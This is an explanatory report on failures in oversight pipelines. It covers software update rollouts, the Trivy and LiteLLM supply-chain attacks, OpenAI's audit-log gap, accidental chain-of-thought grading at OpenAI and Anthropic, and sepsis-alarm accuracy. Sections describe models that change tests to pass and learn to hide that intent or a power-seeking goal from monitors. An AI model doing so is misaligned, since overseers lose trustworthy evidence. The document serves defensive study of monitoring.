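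The same approach would catch some faults in an AI monitor. If the insurance firm tried its new prompt on 10,000 sessions, a false alarm rate of 0.1% should produce about ten alerts. The prompt with the wrong scale would produce none, and the chance of a working prompt doing the same is about one in 22,000. But the sessions would include only 0.1 bad ones on average, so the trial could not show whether the new prompt misses more of them than the old one.

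Replay can fill that gap. The firm runs the new settings on stored records of past sessions whose correct verdicts it knows, and compares the results with those from the old settings. If the old settings caught 300 bad sessions and the new ones catch all 300, the firm can be about 95% confident that the new ones miss fewer than 1% of similar sessions. If any verdicts change, a person should read those sessions before the change goes live. Replay is also fairly safe, since no agent is waiting for the verdict.

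Its weakness, like that of CrowdStrike's tests, is that it covers only what is in the test set. A firm's stored cases are mostly ones that somebody caught, so they may include nothing from a new category. CrowdStrike now tests every field of every rule type with a real pattern. A firm can similarly keep at least one bad case for each category on its list, inventing one where it has no real example. It should send these cases through both the filter and the monitor, because testing either one alone will not reveal a mismatch between them. Since a language model can give different verdicts on the same record, one run per case may not be enough.

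Rollback, or going back to the previous settings, is easy only if the firm saved them together. If an engineer restores the old threshold but keeps the new prompt, the two may not match. Rollback also doesn't correct the results of sessions the monitor already passed under the bad settings. The firm has to score those sessions again, which it can do only if it kept the records.

All of this takes time, and heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that customers who delay their updates also recognize new attacks later. An AI company that has just discovered a new kind of misbehavior would face the same problem. It could run the old and new settings side by side for a while and raise an alert if either flags a session. The company would pay for twice as much monitoring and get more false alarms, but it would keep every alert the old settings would have raised, as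 long as the filter can handle the extra volume.

Loosening a setting is rarely that urgent, so a second person should see the replay results and approve the change before anyone raises a threshold or removes a category. Programmers do the same for each other's code. These reviews will not catch a gradual loss of accuracy, which can happen without anyone editing a setting.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

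CrowdStrike fixed the fault within weeks by correcting the number of fields, making the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and changing the validator. The length check prevents the crash, but a rule that depends on a missing value presumably still won't work, so CrowdStrike also needs a way to find rules that detect nothing.

The company changed its release process too. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told a House subcommittee that the rules now go out gradually, according to SecurityWeek. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by July 2025 customers could set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or lock their systems to a particular version of the rules. The sensor can also detect that a computer keeps crashing and automatically switch it to a safe mode.

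Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the results, SecurityWeek reported. It has also spent two years enabling their products to do more outside the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of the new system for July 2025, and *What's next* announced its general release on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Security products can use it to watch files and programs and block what they do, without kernel code of their own. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms designed to restore the computer.

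The change may have drawbacks. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows, told Cybersecurity Dive before the release that software outside the kernel learns of a new process only after it has started, which may be too late. The new system's ability to block events may partly answer that objection. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, warned that malware could more easily shut down a security product running at the same level as the malware.

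CrowdStrike plans to support the new system in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, but to "augment" Falcon's kernel protection rather than replace it. So for some time, a mistake in the sensor's kernel code could still crash a computer.

Falcon is also starting to control AI systems. In November 2026 CrowdStrike introduced an "AI Kill Switch", which lets customers quickly control access to AI models. The company describes it as a foundation for containing agents across the platform. A mistaken rule in such a control could stop a firm's agents while its computers kept running.

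## How the compromise of the Trivy scanner reached an AI gateway

In March 2026, attackers altered Trivy, a free program that checks software for known security flaws, so that it also stole passwords and keys from the computers it ran on. LiteLLM, a company whose software sits between applications and the AI models they call, used Trivy. Five days later, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software under the company's name. The European Commission also lost data after a thief used the altered scanner to obtain a key to its web hosting.

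### Why a scanner could read publishing keys

Trivy, maintained by the security company Aqua Security, lists the components inside a piece of software and looks each one up in databases of known flaws. According to ARMO, another security vendor, it is the most widely used open-source scanner for cloud software. Many teams run it automatically whenever a programmer changes the code. A build server fetches the new version, tests it, scans it with Trivy and publishes it if nothing fails.

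Publishing to a public software store requires credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, to show that a release comes from the project's owners. Scanning does not require those credentials, but LiteLLM ran every step in one shared environment, according to *Security Townhall Updates*, by its chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The publishing credentials were stored in environment variables, which are named values that the programs running in an environment can usually read. They were also long-lived, so a thief could still use them days later. LiteLLM had not fixed the version of Trivy it ran, so its build could pick up an altered version without anyone at the company changing a setting.

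SolarWinds' Orion needed wide access to monitor a network. Trivy could read LiteLLM's keys only because of where it ran, and LiteLLM could have blocked that access without losing any scanning. Doing so would have followed the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the access its job requires. After the attack, LiteLLM began splitting its build into four isolated environments, with security scans in one and publishing in another. It also began replacing its stored publishing credentials with tokens that expire quickly.

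### An incomplete replacement of credentials

The attackers had already broken into the Trivy project once. In late February they exploited a misconfiguration in its automation on GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, and obtained a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the breach on March 1 and replaced its credentials. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the team missed some, and the attackers used those to keep their access.

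MITRE's public vulnerability record, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), suggests a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of how this happened. The team did not revoke all the old credentials at once, and replacing them took a few days. During that time, the attackers could have used an old token that still worked to copy the new credentials.

The same thing could happen to an oversight pipeline. Suppose the insurance firm from the earlier examples has to replace the keys for its log collector, its monitor and the system that installs both. If it changes the first two on Monday and the installer's key on Wednesday, an intruder who has the installer's key may be able to read the new ones on Tuesday. Revoking all three keys before issuing new ones is safer, but the monitor receives nothing until the new keys are in place, so the firm has to pause its agents or let them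 run unmonitored. That may tempt it to replace the keys one at a time.

Finding every credential is also hard. If a team has 20 credentials and a 98% chance of finding and replacing each one, the chance that it replaces them all is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, assuming the misses are independent.

On March 19 the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and altered two GitHub components that install and run it. Aqua reports that its team contained the attack in about three hours. But according to the Trivy maintainers' advisory, republished by GCVE as *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), one of the altered components remained available for about 12 hours. On March 22 the attackers used a separate set of stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that hosts ready-to-run software.

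### Version labels and content hashes

Some builds received the attackers' code on March 19 even though they were set to use a version that was months or years old. A version label, such as 0.34.0, points to a particular copy of the code, and anyone who controls the project's account may be able to point the label to a different copy. The attackers did this to 76 of the 77 labels on trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside a GitHub build.

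An attacker cannot do the same with a content hash, the kind of fingerprint that SolarWinds signed, because different code has a different hash. A build that specifies a hash gets either the code with that hash or an error.

The three attacks show how much protection each way of naming software gave:

| What the build asked for | Trivy itself, March 19 | trivy-action, March 19 | LiteLLM's Python package, March 24 |
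|---|---|---|---|
| The newest version | Malicious | Safe | Malicious |
| An older version, by its label | Safe | Malicious | Safe |
| A safe version, by its hash | Safe | Safe, with one exception | Safe |

Specifying an older version protected LiteLLM's users because the attackers added new versions and did not change the old ones. It did not protect users of trivy-action, because the attackers had moved that project's old version labels to malicious code.

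The exception in the last row concerns builds that used the hash of a trivy-action version from before April 9, 2025. These builds ran the right trivy-action code, but that code fetched a second component, setup-trivy, by its label, and the attackers had moved all seven of setup-trivy's labels. A build is safe only if it uses hashes for everything it fetches, including whatever its components fetch.

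The attackers altered every trivy-action label except the newest, 0.35.0. The maintainers credit a GitHub feature that locks a release after publication, which they had turned on in early March. Aqua also suggests that this label already pointed to the code the attackers were using as their starting point. GitHub's "Immutable" badge did not reliably show which labels were untouched, because it appeared beside the altered ones too. Aqua thinks the attackers may have locked those labels after altering them.

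Fixed versions do not receive security fixes until somebody updates them. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the public store from which programmers install Python software. Its *Incident Report* (2026) suggests a middle course called a dependency cooldown, in which a computer refuses any package published in, say, the last three days. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI removed the day they were published. But it would also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a vulnerability scanner that can alert a team when an exception is needed.

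A company whose AI monitor runs on a vendor's computers can usually identify the model only by its label, because it cannot compute the hash of a model it does not hold. Some labels are designed to point to different models over time. In November 2026 LiteLLM added support for model names ending in "-latest". A company that chose its monitor this way could get a different model without changing its own settings.

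### What runs in the gateway

LiteLLM's main product is a gateway, a program that receives requests from a company's applications and passes them to AI models. According to its documentation, LiteLLM uses a single format for more than 100 models, retries failed requests automatically, and switches to another deployment if one fails. The gateway can also log every request, record its cost, and send copies to other programs.

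LiteLLM also runs safety checks, called guardrails, that can inspect a request and block it. Its *v1.83.3-stable* release introduced a setting that lets them fail open.

A gateway is therefore a convenient place to record what agents do. If the insurance firm's agent can reach a model only through the gateway, every model request leaves a record, and the firm does not have to change each application separately. That record usually includes the commands the agent ran and their results, because the agent sends the results back to the model to decide what to do next.

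But the gateway also has to hold the firm's keys to every model provider. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes these as the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. The logs can also expose keys. On March 18, six days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM reported a fault in which the gateway logged a request's headers, including access keys in plain text, when a custom guardrail returned the whole request as part of its result. Administrators could read the keys in the cost logs, and so could anyone with access to the company's tracing system, who may be a much larger group.

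That fault involved no attacker, and the gateway kept answering requests normally, but the keys leaked through the records of a safety check. Least privilege for an oversight pipeline should therefore limit what the records contain as well as which accounts can open them. A monitor doesn't need to see the password to judge whether an agent should have logged in to a database, so the log collector can remove it first.

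### Two malicious versions of LiteLLM

At 10:39 UTC on March 24, attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both contained code that stole credentials. LiteLLM believes the compromise began with the Trivy scan in its own build (*Security Update*, 2026), and PyPI gives the same explanation. LiteLLM's source code stayed clean, as SolarWinds' had. The attackers appear to have bypassed the company's build and uploaded the packages directly.

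LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI's timeline gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours. The longer estimates fit the download figures better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, while people normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week. At that rate, there would be only about 60,000 to 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every one were of a malicious version.

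PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in that period simply took the newest version. Some of the people who ran these installations may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it as a component.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle of the program and the components it needs, avoided the malicious packages. LiteLLM builds the image from a list of fixed component versions and does not use the LiteLLM packages that the attackers had uploaded to PyPI, so a new PyPI release could not enter the image automatically.

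Fixed versions were probably only part of the reason. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the credentials exposed to Trivy included those for publishing Docker images. Anyone who had them might have been able to publish a malicious image directly, and fixed versions in the genuine image would not have prevented that.

The public accounts of the attack report that the attackers stole credentials, but not that they changed a guardrail's decision or deleted a record of what an agent had done. However, both versions carried malicious code in the gateway's server program, which handles requests. Code there could have interfered with the logs and guardrails, so the attackers may have had the opportunity to do this but been more interested in the credentials.

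The insurance firm could check for missing records by comparing the gateway's count of requests with the count on its model provider's bill. The provider counts requests on its own computers, which an intruder in the gateway does not control. If the gateway shows 10,000 requests and the bill shows 10,400, the firm should find out where the other 400 came from. The comparison would not reveal a guardrail verdict that someone had changed from "block" to "allow". To detect such a change, the firm could send known-answer tests through the gateway and check whether the bad requests reached the model.

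### Who noticed

The malicious code in Trivy's GitHub components ran before the real scan, which still produced the results users expected. A team that judged the scanner by its output would have had no reason to suspect a compromise.

In LiteLLM's case, the first sign of the compromise was a crash on an outside user's computer, which Snyk reports ran out of memory because of a flaw in the malware. Willison (2026) notes that the user, Callum, published the transcript of the Claude Code conversation in which the malicious package was discovered. PyPI received 13 reports, the first of them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. The packages might have stayed up longer if the attackers had tested their code better.

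The European Commission learned of its breach through its own security monitoring. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reports that a thief obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on March 19 and searched for more credentials that same day. On March 24 the Commission's operations centre received alerts about possible misuse of Amazon's interfaces, a possible account compromise and an unusual amount of network traffic. The Commission told CERT-EU the next day and shut off the access.

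CERT-EU has high confidence that the key was stolen through the altered scanner. The evidence is circumstantial but strong. The Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy through normal updates, the theft happened on the day the attackers altered Trivy, and the thief targeted the kind of credentials the malware was built to collect.

The operations centre could detect the breach because its alerts did not depend on Trivy. They came from activity in the Amazon account and on the network, which the altered scanner could not disguise just by producing a normal report. The Commission would have been worse off with only the list of completed scans as evidence.

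Still, the alerts came five days after the theft. The stolen data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, including 42 internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies. On March 28 an extortion group called ShinyHunters published 91.7 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. According to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach*, it was unknown whether the group had worked with the original thief. The websites kept running, and CERT-EU found no sign that anyone had altered them.

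Least privilege and full replacement of credentials would both have mattered here. The stolen key gave control over other Commission accounts, although a scanner needs only read access, even to inspect a cloud account. CERT-EU found no sign that the thief had moved into those other accounts. The thief had also used the key to create a second one on an existing user's account, so canceling only the stolen key would not have been enough. The Commission disabled both keys.

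Responding faster to Aqua's public warning might have helped more than a better alarm. Aqua published guidance for users on March 20. A week later, CSA Singapore's government advisory *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) told organizations to treat every secret the affected software could reach as exposed and replace it immediately. A user who did so on March 20 would have canceled any stolen keys four days before the Commission's alerts and LiteLLM's malicious releases.

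The Commission was one of many victims. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites a count by the security firm Mandiant of more than 1,000 affected online software environments across the wider campaign. The credentials exposed at Sportradar, a Swiss sports technology company, reportedly included tokens for its monitoring service. Depending on what such tokens permit, a thief could use them to read a company's monitoring data or add false records to it.

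### A second attack on LiteLLM in October

LiteLLM tightened its build after March, but on October 21, 2026, attackers got a malicious version through it. This time the company's own system built, signed and published the release, version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that somebody committed to a public repository in May. The key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it.

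This time the official Docker images were affected. Cornelißen reports that the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images for part of that day. A server that fetched "main-stable" during those hours would have installed one. Requesting an earlier image by its hash would have avoided this.

Keeping the scanner away from the publishing keys could not stop attackers who could tell the publishing system what to release. An approval step also does little if the same attacker can submit a change and approve it. LiteLLM had replaced its exposed credentials in March, but the master key became public two months later. The company would have had to notice that leak and replace the key before anyone used it.

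## How OpenAI lost audit logs and accidentally graded model reasoning

For about three months, from November 2025 to February 2026, OpenAI failed to log many of the administrative changes that customers made on its developer platform. In a separate case, it let automated graders see some models' reasoning during training, which could have taught those models to write less informative reasoning. Neither case involved an attacker, but both affected the evidence that monitors and investigators use. The models' reasoning was still available in full, but it may have become less reliable.

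### A missing setting and a disrupted alarm

An audit log records who changed what in an account, such as who created an access key or removed a user. It does not record an agent's actions, but an investigator may need it to find out how an agent got access. If the insurance firm's agent made requests with a key that nobody recognized, the audit log should show who created the key and when.

OpenAI traces the loss to November 2025, when it split one large service into several smaller ones. One of the new services lacked an environment variable that it needed to publish audit events. The logging failed open, so the service kept making the changes customers requested even though the audit events for those changes never reached the log.

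OpenAI's alerts did not catch the fault promptly because a second, unrelated fault in the same publishing path had disrupted the monitoring. The company also had no alarm for a drop in the number of audit events. It learned of the gap from customers after nearly all of the three months had passed, and opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on February 19, 2026. Engineers found error messages about failed writes, identified the missing variable and deployed a fix by 19:04.

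### What OpenAI could restore

The fault affected 18 types of event, covering access keys, service accounts, invitations, users, projects, rate limits and the organization's settings. OpenAI asked Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for detailed histories of the databases, but Azure had none. OpenAI's own system for copying database changes had not kept a full history either. On February 22, the company began rebuilding what it could from the remaining data.

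| What an investigator might ask about the gap | After the recovery |
|---|---|
| Did somebody create or delete this key, user or project? | OpenAI restored as many of these events as it could |
| Who did it, and from which internet address? | Lost |
| What updates came before the most recent one? | Lost for six types of update |

Suppose that on December 10 somebody at the insurance firm raised the limit on how many requests the agent could make, then lowered it again on January 15. The restored log would show only the January change, without the name of the person who made it. An investigator trying to find out why the agent was so busy over Christmas would not see that the limit had been raised.

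OpenAI suggested that customers check their own identity and change-management records for the period. A firm that logs its administrators' sign-ins might be able to work out who made a change if only one administrator was active at the time.

### Heartbeats and volume alarms

A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends on a schedule to show that it is working. A separate program raises an alarm when the message does not arrive.

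OpenAI's faulty service was still handling requests, so a heartbeat that reported only that the service was running would have continued for all three months. A more useful heartbeat travels the same route as the real records. For example, a script could run a known-answer test every hour by creating a dummy access key in a test account, deleting it, and checking that both events appear in the audit log. But the fault affected only the requests that had moved to one service, so the script would have to make every kind of change that the log is supposed to record. The program that checks for the results should run separately from the publishing path, or one fault could stop both the records and the alarm.

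A volume alarm counts the records and warns when the number falls. OpenAI has added one that counts each type of event separately, which is much more sensitive than counting only the total. For example, if a platform logs 100,000 events a day and 2,000 of them belong to the 18 types that OpenAI lost, losing all 2,000 would lower the total by 2%. That could be mistaken for an ordinary slow day, but the separate counts for all 18 types would drop to zero.

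When a type of event is rare, it takes longer to tell whether its absence from the log means that logging has failed. If an event happens twice a day on average, at random times, about one day in seven will have none. Five days without any would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 such periods, so an alarm set to five days would seldom be wrong, but it would go off five days after the failure began. A single customer has even fewer events to judge by. A firm that creates one key a month on average has a 5% chance of creating none in three months, so an empty log would be weak evidence of a failure. OpenAI can add up the events of all its customers and notice a gap within hours.

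Volume alarms also need a sensible baseline. An alarm that compares today's count with the past month's average will stop firing after a month of zeros. It also can't detect a source that never sent anything. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes a gap the company disclosed that may have been of this kind. Conversations from a vendor that supplied human feedback carried an "internal use" flag, and for almost a year they ran without Anthropic's classifiers for biological risks. The gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. If those conversations had carried the flag from the start, there would have been no drop in the classifiers' traffic for an alarm to detect.

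### A second record

OpenAI is also updating its database objects to record who made each change, so that it can recover this information if the log fails again. This helps only with what the database keeps, so if an object stores just its latest state, each update overwrites the previous state and the name of the person who made it. A second record that keeps the whole history would be better.

Comparing the audit log with a second record can also reveal a gap while it is still small. For example, a program could list the access keys created each day and check that the log has a matching event for each one. OpenAI could probably have done this from the start of the incident, since the missing events concerned keys, users and projects in its databases.

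### Microsoft's missing logs

Microsoft had a similar failure in September 2024. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a bug in its internal monitoring agents, the programs that collect log data, caused a partial loss of more than two weeks of security logs. Techzine's *Microsoft bug crippled security logs* reports that the bug appeared on September 2, and that Microsoft began investigating on September 6 and fixed the problem on September 30. Microsoft fixed it by rolling back a change to the service.

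Microsoft noticed the fault within four days and took more than three weeks to repair it, almost the reverse of what happened at OpenAI. Faster detection let Microsoft start work sooner, but records can keep disappearing until someone finds the cause. The fault affected products including Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which collects a company's security logs and raises alerts. A Sentinel customer could therefore have received fewer alerts that month because the evidence for them had not arrived.

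### Why grading the reasoning can spoil it

The second OpenAI case concerned the chain of thought rather than missing records. The chain of thought is an agent's written reasoning, which a monitor can check for the agent's intentions. The insurance firm's agent might write, "Sorting the archived tables from the live ones will take too long, so I'll delete them all." The commands that follow could look like routine cleaning, but that sentence shows that the agent plans to delete live tables too.

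In work published in March 2025, OpenAI found that reasoning models often state such intentions outright, and that a second model can read the text and flag them. It also found that this openness is easily lost.

The danger comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a grader, which may be a program or another language model, scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose a coding model writes, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll change the test," and then does so. A grader that reads the sentence gives a low score. The model can get a better score next time by leaving the test alone, or by changing it without writing the sentence. If the grader would not have noticed the changed test without that sentence, the second option scores just as well. In OpenAI's study, models under strong pressure of this kind could learn to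 hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

Rewards can also do damage, because a model whose grader prefers confident, orderly reasoning may learn to leave out the doubts and false starts that would have helped a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore asks developers to consider how their development decisions affect the reasoning. The simplest precaution is to show the grader only the model's actions and answer.

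### OpenAI's audit of its training

OpenAI discovered in 2026 that it had not always taken this precaution. It built a system to automatically detect when training exposed a model's reasoning to a grader, ran it on earlier training runs, and found that some graders had received the reasoning. The company showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, which published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

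The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI investigated whether the grading had changed how the models reasoned and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely.

One test compared graders that could see the model's reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed with each other about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. Seeing the reasoning therefore had no large effect on the scores.

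OpenAI also measured how useful the reasoning was to a monitor, using a score from its earlier paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for the score, g-mean2. It is usually defined as the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and leaves 95% of harmless ones unflagged scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores zero. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

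OpenAI ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. The amounts tested did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

### What the tests could not rule out

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern was about effects too rare or too small for the tests to measure.

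The review considers a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized it only in those. That would be about 15 trajectories per million (the review gives 150, apparently because of a multiplication error). Over a long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. The monitorability score might not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be as clear as before. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

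The comparison of graders had a similar limit. If two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their instructions, a further 1% caused by access to the reasoning could go unnoticed. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the reasoning changed 1% of the scores on 1.5% of those tokens, that would still affect 1.5 billion tokens of training, which could be more than in almost any published experiment on the subject. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

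Redwood estimated a perhaps 3% chance that the accident had suppressed signs of misaligned goals or similar evidence. Even if it had, Redwood thought the reasoning would probably still show when the model was about to do something damaging, so a monitor watching for harmful actions would work about as well as before. Researchers trying to learn the model's goals would be affected more. A later model trained partly on the affected model's output might also inherit the problem.

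Redwood notes that rewarding a model for how its final answers look can also change its reasoning, even when the grader never sees that reasoning. Redwood thinks it very plausible that this has a larger effect than the small amount of accidental grading OpenAI found.

### Anthropic's repeated accidents

Anthropic disclosed a larger accident in April 2026. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know at the time whether the exposure had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

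Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

Redwood suggested having someone read exactly what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. The table shows how often this check would have found at least one exposed episode. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and are lower bounds.

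| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

The August figure for Mythos Preview is below April's 8%, perhaps because it counts only exposed episodes that Anthropic went on to train on.

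Someone who knew to look for exposed reasoning would thus have caught the largest accidents in an afternoon of reading. According to a news story on the investor site Webull, new controls at Anthropic are meant to bring the share of samples with exposed reasoning below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a person would need to read about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. Software can do this better. Redwood proposes taking stored episodes, changing only the reasoning, and scoring them again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader is probably reading the reasoning.

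Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing that almost all of them were fixed. According to Mowshowitz, it now thinks the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it saw no evidence of damage to the reasoning's faithfulness, which is a separate property.

### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A model's reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to detect a particular kind of behavior. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence for one property does not establish the other. To show faithfulness, a researcher has to look inside the model and test whether a step described in the reasoning helps cause the answer. To show monitorability, the researcher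 tests whether a monitor does better than a simple baseline on new cases.

They studied open models that looked for security flaws in computer code. In one of them, DeepSeek-14B, they removed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. The result has borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that the model's written reasoning had some connection with what drove its answers.

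A jury of three OpenAI models nevertheless had trouble judging the same analyses. Given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer, it had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It chose the right label 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models studied, it recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one mistake, it accepted an invented flaw that an independent expert had rejected.

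In a second study, models answered factual questions that came with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor reliably identified which answers the hint had changed. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test did not show that the reasoning had helped the monitor. Seven analyses of model internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behavior, leaving the reasoning's faithfulness unverified.

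A model's written reasoning can help a monitor even when it is incomplete. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a full account of how it reasons. But it argues that a model can do only limited work without writing anything down, so a task that takes many steps in sequence should leave traces in the text. In one test, researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that the model relied on the ordinary meaning of its reasoning rather than on a code hidden in the wording. Anthropic's argument is weaker for harmful acts that take little planning, such as quietly doing a task badly.

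A model can also become harder to monitor while behaving better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, but that its reasoning is harder to monitor, partly because Astra is less likely to include incriminating information.

A firm can measure how much the agent's reasoning helps its monitor by running the monitor twice on the same known bad sessions, once with the reasoning and once without. If the insurance firm's monitor catches 270 of 300 with the reasoning and 180 without it, the reasoning accounts for 90 catches. The firm should repeat the test when it changes the agent's model, using new sessions from that model with the same kinds of misbehavior. If the monitor now catches 200 with the reasoning and still 180 without it, most of the benefit is gone, even though the monitor hasn't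 changed.

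## How the Epic sepsis alarm shows drift in a monitoring model

Hospitals have used automated monitors for years, and outside researchers have measured how well one of the most common ones works. It warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the monitor in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Like a monitor for AI agents, it scores many cases, most of them harmless, and alerts busy people to a few.

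### A hospital checks its own alarm

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the model used there. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. They compared the scores with a definition of sepsis close to the one Medicare uses, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

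Epic had reported an accuracy of 76% to 83%, but the team measured 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. These figures are the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%.

With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the hospital stays divided as follows:

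| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The detection rate was therefore 33% and the false alarm rate 17%. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because the patient had received timely antibiotics in 660 of the 843 cases.

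In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also miss more cases than the 1,709 the model had already missed. It would not change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

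The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model had learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized them.

In the University of Michigan's later account, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens says she suspects that some of the model's inputs also reveal what clinicians already think. A blood culture test, for instance, usually means that somebody has noticed symptoms. An AI monitor could have the same weakness. If the insurance firm's test sessions include the user typing "stop, those are live tables", a monitor can score well by reacting to the user but be no help when no user is watching.

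### Poor from the start or getting worse

The Michigan result is evidence that the model was inaccurate, but not that it had drifted. The study covered one period, and nobody had measured the model at Michigan earlier using the same definition of sepsis, so it may have been just as inaccurate on its first day. Epic had developed the model on data from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Patients and medical practice may have changed by 2018, but the study could not separate the effect of any such change from the effect of using a different definition.

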